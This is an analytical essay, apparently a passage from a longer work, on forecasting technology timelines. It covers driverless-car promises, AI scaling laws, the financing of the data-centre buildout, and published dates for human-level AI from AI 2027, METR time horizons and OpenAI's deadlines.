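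Tesla's reply has the same weakness. The company claims "zero notable incidents" over 380,000 unsupervised miles, according to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*. At the rate Waymo gives for human drivers in Austin, a person would be in 1.2 injury crashes on average over that distance, and would have a 29% chance of being in none.

### Did the dates do any good?

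Waymo, the company that succeeded, used little of the money that the early enthusiasm attracted. Google started the project in 2009, years before the rush, and Waymo took its first outside investment in March 2020, after Tesla and GM had each missed a date. Waymo may have gained indirectly, since rivals trained engineers and gave lidar makers customers, and Alphabet might have been less patient if nobody else had seemed close. These benefits are plausible but hard to measure, and they look small next to the $10 billion that GM spent.

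Tesla's promises had a clearer effect on its engineering. From October 2016 it told buyers that their cars had all the hardware needed to drive themselves, and it charged extra for the software. Adding lidar later would have meant admitting that those cars could not do what their owners had paid for. This early promise made the design harder to change, which fits Van Lente's account of promises turning into requirements. Musk conceded in January 2025 that many of the cars would need new computers anyway. Waymo argues that improving driver assistance until it becomes full autonomy is a "false summit" (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*). Tesla's driverless miles in Texas weaken that argument, though they don't yet show that cameras alone are as safe.

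The best evidence that a deadline encouraged unsafe testing comes from Uber. In March 2018 one of its test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The New York Times reported that Uber's cars there struggled to go 13 miles before the driver had to take over, while Waymo's managed 5,600. Uber had nevertheless cut the staff in each car from two to one. Its team was preparing a demonstration ride for the new chief executive and hoped to open a driverless service by the end of the year. DARPA's Autonomous Land Vehicle project also worked towards a series of demonstrations, but on a closed course. The evidence against Cruise's schedule is weaker, because the lawyers GM hired to investigate mainly blamed poor leadership and hostility towards regulators.

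The disappointment may have cut off funding for companies that were close to succeeding. Argo had cars on the road without drivers when it closed, and Cruise had paying customers before its accident. Either might be a real competitor today. But Alphabet's division for newer businesses, which includes Waymo, lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. Even the leader still seems to need very large sums, so Farley's remark about profits has held up well after four years. Rising interest rates in 2022 would also have made Argo hard to fund even if nobody had promised a date.

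Ford correctly predicted in 2016 that driverless cars would first appear as level 4 taxis in cities, but it was wrong about when they would arrive and who would build them. The date alone can determine whether an investment is worthwhile. Suppose an investor who needs a return of 15% a year spends $1 billion on a stake that will be worth $3 billion when robotaxis arrive. If they arrive in five years, the stake is worth $1.49 billion today. If they take ten, it is worth $740 million, so the investor has overpaid even though the technology worked as promised.

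Zimmer was wrong about the scale as well as the date. Waymo's 400,000 weekly rides in February 2026 equaled only about 2% of the roughly 19 million rides a week that Lyft provided in late 2025. Musk promised a privately owned car that could drive itself anywhere, and no such car is on the road yet. But when Argo closed in 2022, Waymo had already been carrying passengers in Phoenix for two years with nobody at the wheel, so it was also a mistake to conclude from the closure that driverless cars would never work.

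## AI scaling laws and the data centre buildout

The promised dates for driverless cars rested on a few years of uneven counts of how often human drivers had to take over. Companies that train large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, have a much smoother curve to extrapolate. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size, its training data and the computing power (compute) used to train it. Executives have cited scaling laws to support data centre spending that now runs to hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

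### The formula of 2020

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, which is easier to interpret. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes on web text. The largest had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. If they had plenty of data and chose the best model size for each compute budget, the loss L followed a simple formula:

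L = (310,000,000 / C)^0.05

C is the compute in petaflop/s-days, each about 8.6 × 10^19 calculations. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a fall of about 11%.

| Compute (petaflop/s-days) | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 | 14.3 |
| 10 | 2.37 | 10.7 |
| 100 | 2.11 | 8.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.88 | 6.6 |
| 10,000 | 1.68 | 5.4 |

Each row uses ten times as much compute as the one above and brings a slightly smaller improvement. Halving the loss takes about a million (2^20) times as much compute.

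The formula fitted the researchers' data over a 100-million-fold range of compute, but they had no theory to explain it and so could not tell when to trust it. They expected it to fail eventually, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Two of their formulas contradicted each other at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, because the amount of data would be growing too slowly to reach the predicted loss. They thought this point was still far off, but their estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. DeepMind's 2021 model Gopher used about 6,700 petaflop/s-days.

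### The correction of 2022

The 2020 paper also recommended that a company with ten times the compute make its model 5.5 times as large and train it on only 1.8 times as much data. Companies did build much larger models without adding much data. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, Gopher had 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion, yet all three were trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

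For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models and found that model size and training data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for a tenfold increase in computing budget. They traced the error made by Kaplan's team partly to the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each step and should shrink towards the end of training. Kaplan's team had used the same learning-rate schedule for every run. A model whose loss they measured partway through had not yet made its final small adjustments, so it looked worse than a model whose schedule had been set for a shorter run. Most of the Kaplan team's models were also much smaller than Hoffmann's.

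To test the correction, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters, was trained on more than four times the data, and beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. It was also cheaper to run, because a smaller model uses less computing for each answer. A replication attempt, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), disputed the precision of one of the three methods behind the result, but the standard advice was still to increase model size and data in equal proportion.

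The 2022 paper also added a floor to the formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. If E were 1.7, cutting the loss from 2.0 to 1.9 would lower it by only 5%, but would eliminate a third of the loss that can be removed.

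The response to the 2020 paper "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" is unusually clear evidence of a published formula changing what companies built. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the race to build larger models to that paper. For about two years, its readers spent large sums on models that were too big for the amount of data they were trained on.

### A curve without dates

Unlike Moore's law, which has a doubling time, neither scaling formula includes time, so anyone who wants a date from them has to assume how fast compute will grow. That growth depends on how much companies spend, how much computing each dollar buys, and how efficiently their methods use it. A method that reaches the same loss with a third of the compute has the same effect as tripling the number of chips.

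The table uses invented growth rates, and its rows differ only in spending. In every row, each year a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing and efficiency triples.

| Spending each year | Growth in effective compute | Time to cut the loss by 11% |
|---|---|---|
| Rises 2.5 times | 10.5 times a year | 12 months |
| Stays flat | 4.2 times a year | 19 months |
| Halves | 2.1 times a year | 37 months |

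Under the same scaling law, an AI system that needs three such cuts would arrive in three years according to the first row, almost five according to the second and more than nine according to the third.

Forecasts of this kind therefore depend on the investment they are used to justify. An investor who pays for a data centre because a chart shows AI gaining some ability in 2029 is relying on a growth rate that assumes investors, including this one, will keep spending. If enough of them lose confidence, lower spending delays the ability, and the doubters appear to have been right about the technology. Efficiency gains also depend partly on spending, since researchers need compute to test new methods.

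*AI's Scale* (MacKenzie, 2026) cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that the compute used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since the early 2010s. That growth started from very little. In 2012 AlexNet, the image-recognition program that drew attention to neural networks, ran on two graphics chips in a student's bedroom. Training budgets could therefore grow for years before they strained any large company's finances.

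### How the law reached the budgets

OpenAI believed in scale before it had a formula for how models improve with size. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has said the founders had a "religious" level of belief that bigger models would keep improving. OpenAI later said that it began calculating in 2017 how much compute AGI might require, and concluded that it would need billions of dollars a year, far more than it could raise as a non-profit. In 2019 it set up a profit-making arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft. In January 2020 Kaplan and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, published "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models", which gave the company evidence for a plan it had already adopted.

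In January 2025 OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Emirati investor MGX announced Stargate, a venture to build American data centres for OpenAI. They said it would invest $500 billion over four years, starting with $100 billion immediately, but they did not specify any result that the AI had to achieve.

Altman gave the reasoning in a blog post less than three weeks later. He wrote that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and that spending "arbitrary amounts of money" appears to bring "continuous and predictable gains". Research on scaling supports part of this, since its formulas predict loss over a very wide range of compute. But it takes a further inference to conclude that a model with lower loss has more "intelligence", and another to conclude that it will bring in more revenue.

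MacKenzie, a sociologist who has written about both finance and AI, points to the word "log". On a logarithmic curve, each equal gain requires multiplying the resources, so the return on each extra dollar keeps shrinking. He sees two reasons why companies keep spending anyway. They may expect the best model to take most of the market, even if it is only slightly better, or they may hope that small improvements will suddenly add up to AGI.

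Altman had an answer in the same post, which argued that equal steps in intelligence become more and more valuable. Who is right depends on how fast the value grows. Suppose the first tenfold increase in compute costs $1 billion and earns $5 billion, and each later one costs ten times as much as the last. If earnings grow only fivefold each time, the first three steps make money, but the fourth costs $1 trillion and earns $625 billion. If they grow twelvefold, the fourth step earns more than $8 trillion. The scaling law doesn't include prices, so it can't be used to tell which case is closer to the truth.

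MacKenzie's other argument is about data. He quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who says that compute keeps growing while the supply of human text does not, "because we have but one internet". AI-generated text might fill the gap, but it can also make models worse. A researcher who works on Maltese told MacKenzie that much of the Maltese text online is bad machine translation, and that a model trained on all the online text is much worse than one trained on a careful selection.

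### The sudden fall in loss in 2026

MacKenzie thought an AI bubble would end most mildly if each new model improved disappointingly little on the last. So far, loss has instead been falling faster. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports the loss of the company's models on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 of these models. Until February 2026 the loss was falling by 0.022 a year. Since then it has fallen by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

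A rough calculation shows that compute alone would be hard pressed to explain this. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) gives GPT-3.5's loss in this series as about 0.99. At the earlier rate of decline, the loss would have been around 0.9 at the start of 2026. A fall of 0.156 from there is 17%, which would take about 45 times as much compute in a single year with the 2020 exponent. That is roughly ten times the growth that Epoch AI found. The exponent for computer code may well differ from the one for web text, but the gap is large enough to suggest that OpenAI's methods improved too.

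How unusual the fall is depends partly on how one fits the trend lines. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that other fits give a speed-up of four to ten times, and that METR sees a similar but less clear change at Anthropic. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw suggests that OpenAI struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, then solved the problem in early 2026 and released two years of accumulated improvements at once. If so, part of the fall is a one-off, and extending the steeper line into 2027 would be a mistake. This explanation is plausible because the figure barely moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, as Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026)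 notes. The same post reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the curve's shape comes from the way OpenAI measured it.

OpenAI's models became much more capable during those flat years. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. When loss fell suddenly in 2026, two capability indexes showed no matching break. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long answers to work through a problem, a skill that raises index scores but that loss does not measure. A date extrapolated from loss would therefore have been too late in 2024 and might be too early now.

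Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the recent growth in what models can do has come from better algorithms rather than more compute. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 calculations, and outsiders had usually overestimated how many it used.

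Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the sources of efficiency gains. They combined each year's publicly known training methods, from 2019 to 2025, with each year's public datasets. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better model design cut it by a factor of 3.7. This supports the Maltese researcher's point about careful selection and weakens Sutskever's argument, since companies can improve their data even when they can't find more of it. But the experiments were tiny, using at most 10^19 calculations each, so the split could be quite different for the largest models.

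MacKenzie can be right that returns to compute diminish even while progress speeds up, because better methods shift the whole curve. But if methods matter this much, the scaling law is a weaker justification for a huge building programme. A 200-megawatt campus holds about 1,170 racks of 72 chips each. If every chip sustained 10^15 calculations a second, the campus could perform 10^26 calculations in about two weeks. American developers may complete more than 900 times that capacity by 2032, in the scenario described below. Most of it would have to serve other purposes, such as reinforcement learning, experiments and answering customers' questions. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so experiments could absorb a good deal. Customer demand has to be forecast separately, because scaling laws don't cover it.

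Pachocki published the loss figures mainly to slow AI development. He proposed that AI companies adopt common limits on loss, and that each promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. This schedule would have milestones but no dates. Kaplan welcomed the data but pointed out that a company held at a limit could put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, or use the time to find better training methods. When chipmakers tried to return to a slower cycle, each had a reason to abandon it, and AI companies would have the same reason.

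### The $10 trillion scenario

The most widely discussed estimate of the buildout's cost comes from *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), a Brookings Institution conference paper. A campus that draws one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, costs roughly $41 billion. If American developers complete 183 gigawatts by 2032 and have another 118 under way, they will spend $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, about $7.5 trillion of it on the completed 183 gigawatts and the rest on projects that finish later. The total averages 3.63% of US GDP a year, a larger share than the country spent on its canals, railways, electrification, highways or telecommunications in their boom years.

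A later draft cut the total to nearly $9 trillion, or 3.2% of GDP, but raised the capacity to 188 gigawatts. The table compares both drafts with two bank estimates that MacKenzie cites.

| Estimate | What it covers | Total | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley | Data centres worldwide, 2025–28 | $2.9 trillion | $0.7 trillion |
| Citigroup | AI investment worldwide, 2025–30 | $7.8 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
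| Van Nieuwerburgh, September 2026 | The United States, 2025–32 | $10.3 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| Van Nieuwerburgh, later draft | The United States, 2025–32 | Nearly $9 trillion | $1.1 trillion |

Greenstein (2026), in *The 3 Percent Data Center Scenario Is Not a Forecast*, objects to how people have used the 3% of GDP figure. Van Nieuwerburgh assumed a boom of that size to study how it might be financed, basing the scenario on a consulting firm's records of thousands of planned and actual projects. People online turned it into a claim that data centres "would require" 3% of GDP. Greenstein worries that officials will plan power lines, tax breaks and zoning around that claim. The Commerce Department's use of UUNET's 100-day figure is a good reason to take his worry seriously.

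Greenstein thinks half of the 3.2% is plausible, which would be about $4.5 trillion over the eight years. But the five largest American builders (Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) spent more than $400 billion in 2025, and Van Nieuwerburgh expects them to spend more than $800 billion in 2026. If all of that counted towards the total, only $3.3 trillion would be left for the next six years, or $550 billion a year, well below the rate he expects for 2026. Some of it doesn't count, because these companies also build abroad and buy things other than data centres, but the figures also leave out other developers' spending. Greenstein's lower figure therefore probably requires spending to fall after 2026, while Van Nieuwerburgh's requires it to rise by about half. Either could happen, so it would be sensible for planners to prepare for both.

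Publishing the scenario could also partly prevent it from coming true, because residents who read that hundreds of gigawatts of data centres are coming have more reason to fight the first one near them. Gearino (2026), in *Data Center Forecasts Keep Climbing and So Does Public Opposition*, describes trouble with local consent, energy supply and the companies' finances.

### Paying for it

The five companies' capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as chips and buildings) was about $97 billion in 2020. It then grew by about a third a year until 2025 and roughly doubled in 2026, when it is due to exceed for the first time the cash their businesses generate. It can't keep doubling, because four more years of that would bring it to nearly $13 trillion in 2030, more than a third of American GDP. So any AI timeline that assumes rapid growth in compute will soon have to assume that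 more of that growth comes from cheaper chips and better methods, and less from spending.

The revenue needed to pay for all this depends heavily on how long the chips last. Computing equipment makes up about two-thirds of the cost of a one-gigawatt campus, or $28 billion of $41 billion. If that equipment lasts five years and the rest lasts 20, the owner must earn about $6.3 billion a year to recover the money, before paying for interest, electricity or staff. For 183 gigawatts, that is $1.1 trillion a year. If the chips last three years, the total rises to $1.8 trillion a year. AI companies' revenue has grown faster than most forecasters expected, but it is still far below both figures.

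The AI companies could also overbuild, as the long-distance carriers did, because they are competing for the same customers. If five of them each build for 40% of the market, together they will have twice the capacity it needs.

As their spending outgrows their cash, the companies are turning to leases, joint ventures and private lenders. Van Nieuwerburgh's main example is Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana. In October 2025, funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl took 80% of a joint venture to build the campus for about $27 billion, and Meta kept 20%. Meta leases the buildings for an initial four years. If it leaves during the first 16 years, it may have to cover part of any loss in the buildings' value, up to a cap.

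These arrangements let Meta build more without putting all the debt on its own books. But Van Nieuwerburgh argues that they change the risk rather than remove it. Individual campuses carry more debt, outsiders find it harder to see who owes what, and many loans depend on the same few tenants.

### If the demand arrives late

AI chips will lose most of their value if they sit unused for years, whereas fibre kept most of its value until traffic grew. A 200-megawatt campus costs $8.2 billion, of which $5.6 billion goes on computing equipment. If the campus opens three years before anybody needs it, and the equipment lasts five years, the equipment loses $3.4 billion of its value before it earns anything. The buildings and power supply, if they last 20 years, lose only about $400 million. Together these losses come to 46% of the original investment, compared with 15% if everything lasted 20 years.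 A bust would leave behind useful buildings and power connections, but they make up only about a third of the cost.

If demand for a data centre comes late, who takes the loss depends on the contracts. Suppose investors put $500 million into a building and borrow $2.1 billion, and the tenant's rent repays $400 million of the loan over four years. If the tenant then leaves and the building sells for $1.2 billion, the investors lose their whole stake and the lenders are still owed $500 million. If the tenant had guaranteed the building's value, it would have to cover some or all of that shortfall. Late demand can therefore hurt a pension fund that bought the debt or a technology company's shareholders, and each may think the other is carrying the risk. The largest companies could probably survive a few bad years, but a specialist developer with one tenant might not.

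Electricity customers who never chose to invest can also lose money. A utility that expects a new data centre may build power lines and plants for it, and regulators often let the utility recover the cost from all its customers. Fortune's *Data centers went from 3% of Oregon’s power use to 23%* (2026) reports that data centres account for 96% of the growth in Oregon's electricity sales since 2020. If a utility planned for such growth and it didn't happen, there would be few other new customers to share the cost.

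Utilities also find it hard to know how much demand is real. A developer who needs one 200-megawatt site may ask five utilities for power and build wherever the connection comes first. Each utility records 200 megawatts, so their forecasts add up to 1,000. Making developers pay for the power they request helps expose the duplicates. In 2025 AEP Ohio began requiring large new data centres to pay for at least 85% of the power they had asked for, whether or not they used it. Its list of requests shrank from about 30 gigawatts to 13.

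## Published dates for human-level AI

Scaling laws contain no dates, so estimates of when AI will match people have to come from other sources. Since 2024, outside forecasters have written detailed scenarios, METR has measured a trend that readers can extrapolate, and OpenAI has set itself deadlines. Many of the resulting dates fall in 2027 or 2028, but they refer to quite different milestones.

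### Two scenarios that pointed to 2027

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI until that spring, published a long series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. He thought it "strikingly plausible" that AI models could do an AI researcher's job by 2027. He estimated that the compute behind leading models was growing about threefold a year and that better algorithms added roughly another factor of three, which together multiply effective compute by about ten each year, or 10,000 in four years. He also expected gains from turning chatbots into agents that can operate a computer and work on one task for days. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4, released four years later, to a clever high-school student, and he expected another jump of that size by 2027.

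Aschenbrenner had data for the growth in compute, but he relied on judgement to compare models to school students and researchers, because no formula converts a lower loss into a school year or a research job. He argued that once AI could do research, millions of copies could make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. He wanted the US government to take charge of the work and stay ahead of China.

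Ten months later, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) told the story of a fictional company, OpenBrain, that automates coding around the start of 2027 and has superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly everything, by the end of the year. The team wrote the story one period at a time, then scrapped it and wrote it again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

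The forecast's date for automated coding comes partly from extending the trend in time horizons, the length of task that an AI can complete. It allows for the trend to speed up, so that by 2027 AIs could complete tasks that take a person years. The later dates depend on how much AI speeds up AI research. Suppose human researchers alone would need ten years to get from AI that automates coding to AI that automates research. If AI makes the work five times as fast, it takes two years. If AI makes the first half of the work five times as fast and the second half 20 times as fast, it takes 15 months. In 2025 nobody had seen speed-ups like these, so the second half of the forecast was much more speculative than the first.

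The year in the title of *AI 2027* was the authors' most likely single year, not their median. Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 15%, 2029 12% and 2030 10%, and spreads the other 43% over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the forecaster gives it an 80% chance of being wrong, and the median is 2030. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post that accompanied the scenario, says that Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing. The team kept 2027 because he still thought it was the most likely year, and because changing it "would be annoying". Another author, Eli Lifland, had a median of 2030 for AI that codes better than the best people. The team added a clarification to the website in November 2025, after many readers had taken the title as a prediction.

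### How the authors moved their dates

| Date of the estimate | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | Intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves AI | 2027 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 (all the authors of the update) |

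An automated coder exists when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman researcher exists when the company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. Because the second milestone is harder, the November revision is larger than it looks in the table.

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the team's previous model had. This was in large part because the team had become less confident that AI would speed up research significantly before it fully automated coding. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the estimate more than a year earlier.

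In August 2026 AI Futures Project added a method simple enough to check with a calculator. It starts from coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. The method assumes that the gain, which is the uplift minus one, keeps doubling at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 and a doubling time of five months, and thought an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of about 20. On those estimates, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes just over four doublings, or 21 months.

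| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time of the gain | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 (roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound) | 5 months | Spring 2030 |
| 2 (Kokotajlo's estimate) | 5 months | Spring 2028 |
| 4 (a survey of Anthropic's staff) | 2 months | Early 2027 |

The bottom row uses the survey results as reported, including the growth from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, though the authors suspect that employees exaggerate. The arithmetic is the same in every row. The three-year spread comes from disagreement about how much AI helps programmers today and how quickly that help is growing. Both questions seem much easier to answer than when AI will automate programmers' jobs.

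The reversal in November came from a single document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). To produce it, METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up.

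In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI had sped up progress to 1.7 times what it would otherwise have been. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, they had put the chance of this happening by November at less than 4%. They had lengthened their timelines in 2025 because they doubted that AI would speed up research so early, but the evidence now suggested that it was doing so. They put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

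Outsiders can't check most of what this revision depends on. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR's estimate also falls to 1.4 times when models from all developers are included. But the sudden fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026 is separate evidence that something sped up. The direction of the revision looks reasonable, but the forecast moved this far because of one report and could move back just as quickly.

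Since August the authors have also said explicitly that their dates assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, which makes the dates closer to scenarios. If governments or companies deliberately slow development and 2027 ends without the predicted advances, the forecast will not have failed.

### How METR measures the trend

METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, defines a time horizon by how long a task takes a human expert and how reliably an AI agent completes it. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the procedure. METR first times skilled people doing the tasks, and each model then tries each task around eight times. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time, and reads off the human time at which that chance is 50%.

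Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of the tasks that take a person 15 minutes, 50% of those that take two hours, and 10% of those that take 16 hours. Its 50% time horizon is two hours. A curve fitted to these results gives an 80% horizon of only about 32 minutes, which is the more useful figure for a manager who needs reliable work. Both horizons measure how long the tasks take a person, though the AI may finish them in a few minutes.

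METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which estimated a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and found that the longest horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR revised its task set and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models (METR 2026). Most of the new figures lay within the old margins of error, but the recent trend looked steeper. A forum post also titled *METR Time Horizons* estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. The post predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizeable share of companies' compute.

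That slowdown had not appeared by November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) repeats a report that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a week of work, and that the length of the tasks they can finish doubles every 3.6 months. The table extends that trend from one working week. A working year of 2,000 hours is 50 times as long as a working week of 40 hours, so reaching it takes 5.6 doublings.

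| Doubling time | Growth in a year | From a week to a year |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 40 months (early 2030) |
| 4 months | 8 times | 23 months (autumn 2028) |
| 3.6 months | 10 times | 20 months (summer 2028) |

The doublings may also get shorter. If the next one takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches a working year after 18 months and becomes infinite after 40. An infinite horizon means that the AI succeeds at least half the time on tasks of any length. Past data cannot establish whether the doublings will keep getting shorter, and the AI Futures Project gives this as one reason it relies less on time horizons than it used to. Another is that nobody knows which horizon would amount to full automation of coding.

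### Objections to the trend

The newest figures are very imprecise. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few tasks that long, and had often guessed the human times instead of measuring them. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used longer and more open-ended tasks to update METR's capability estimates in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They add in the post's full title that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

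Errors in the time horizons have a fairly small effect on the dates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon is 17 hours rather than 40, the dates in the table move later by 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months at the current pace. The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, because the human times for those tasks would then be too short. Only METR has the data to check this.

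Measuring progress by the time-horizon trend also assumes that every doubling is equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30 were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, so the trend overstates progress in the years when models were crossing that range. The recent trend is less affected, because above 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time.

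The most serious objection is that METR's original tasks mostly have answers a computer can check, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the trend with figures that OpenAI and Google released on their internal work. At 80% reliability, Naam's reconstruction of the METR trend gives a horizon 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the gap between METR's tasks and typical work at AI companies at only a factor of two or three, but it finds horizons about 20 times as long as METR's on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check.

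How much this matters depends on whether the gap is stable. With a doubling time of four months, a constant factor of three delays everything by about six months, and a factor of 33 delays it by about 20 months. Redwood thinks the gap is not growing quickly. Naam finds that it widened between June and October 2026. If it keeps widening, adding a fixed delay to the dates will not correct them.

METR's own November results give some support to Naam. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to investigate is a large part of research, so a model could reach a one-year time horizon on coding tasks and still be a poor researcher.

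### OpenAI's two deadlines

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. He also called these goals the core of OpenAI's research programme, which makes them targets, though he worded them as forecasts. Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026) reports both statements and OpenAI's announcement in early September 2026 that it had met the first deadline. Constantin's *'We now have an AI research intern'* (2026) reports that Altman repeated the claim at a developer conference at the end of that month.

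OpenAI describes the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is believable, since METR's figures for OpenAI's models are in the same range. But OpenAI both defined the goal and judged whether it had been met, and limiting the intern to well-defined tasks under human direction excludes most of what METR found the models bad at. The researcher planned for 2028 would presumably have to choose its own questions, so meeting the 2026 deadline is only weak evidence about whether OpenAI will meet the 2028 one.

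OpenAI's date for an automated AI researcher sounded ambitious when Altman announced it, but it is now later than the date Lifland and colleagues expect for a more demanding milestone.

Anthropic went further than OpenAI by predicting "powerful AI" for late 2026 or early 2027. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes this as AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction, but argues that it is unlikely to come true and criticizes Anthropic for naming no earlier milestones. OpenAI's intern gave outsiders such a milestone to look for.

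### What the dates have changed

Plenty of evidence shows that people have read these forecasts. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer, Zhengdong Wang, who calls METR's measure many people's introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal. Vice President J. D. Vance said in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*, and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2026, according to AI Futures Project. But this evidence does not show that anyone changed a budget or a law because of a forecast.

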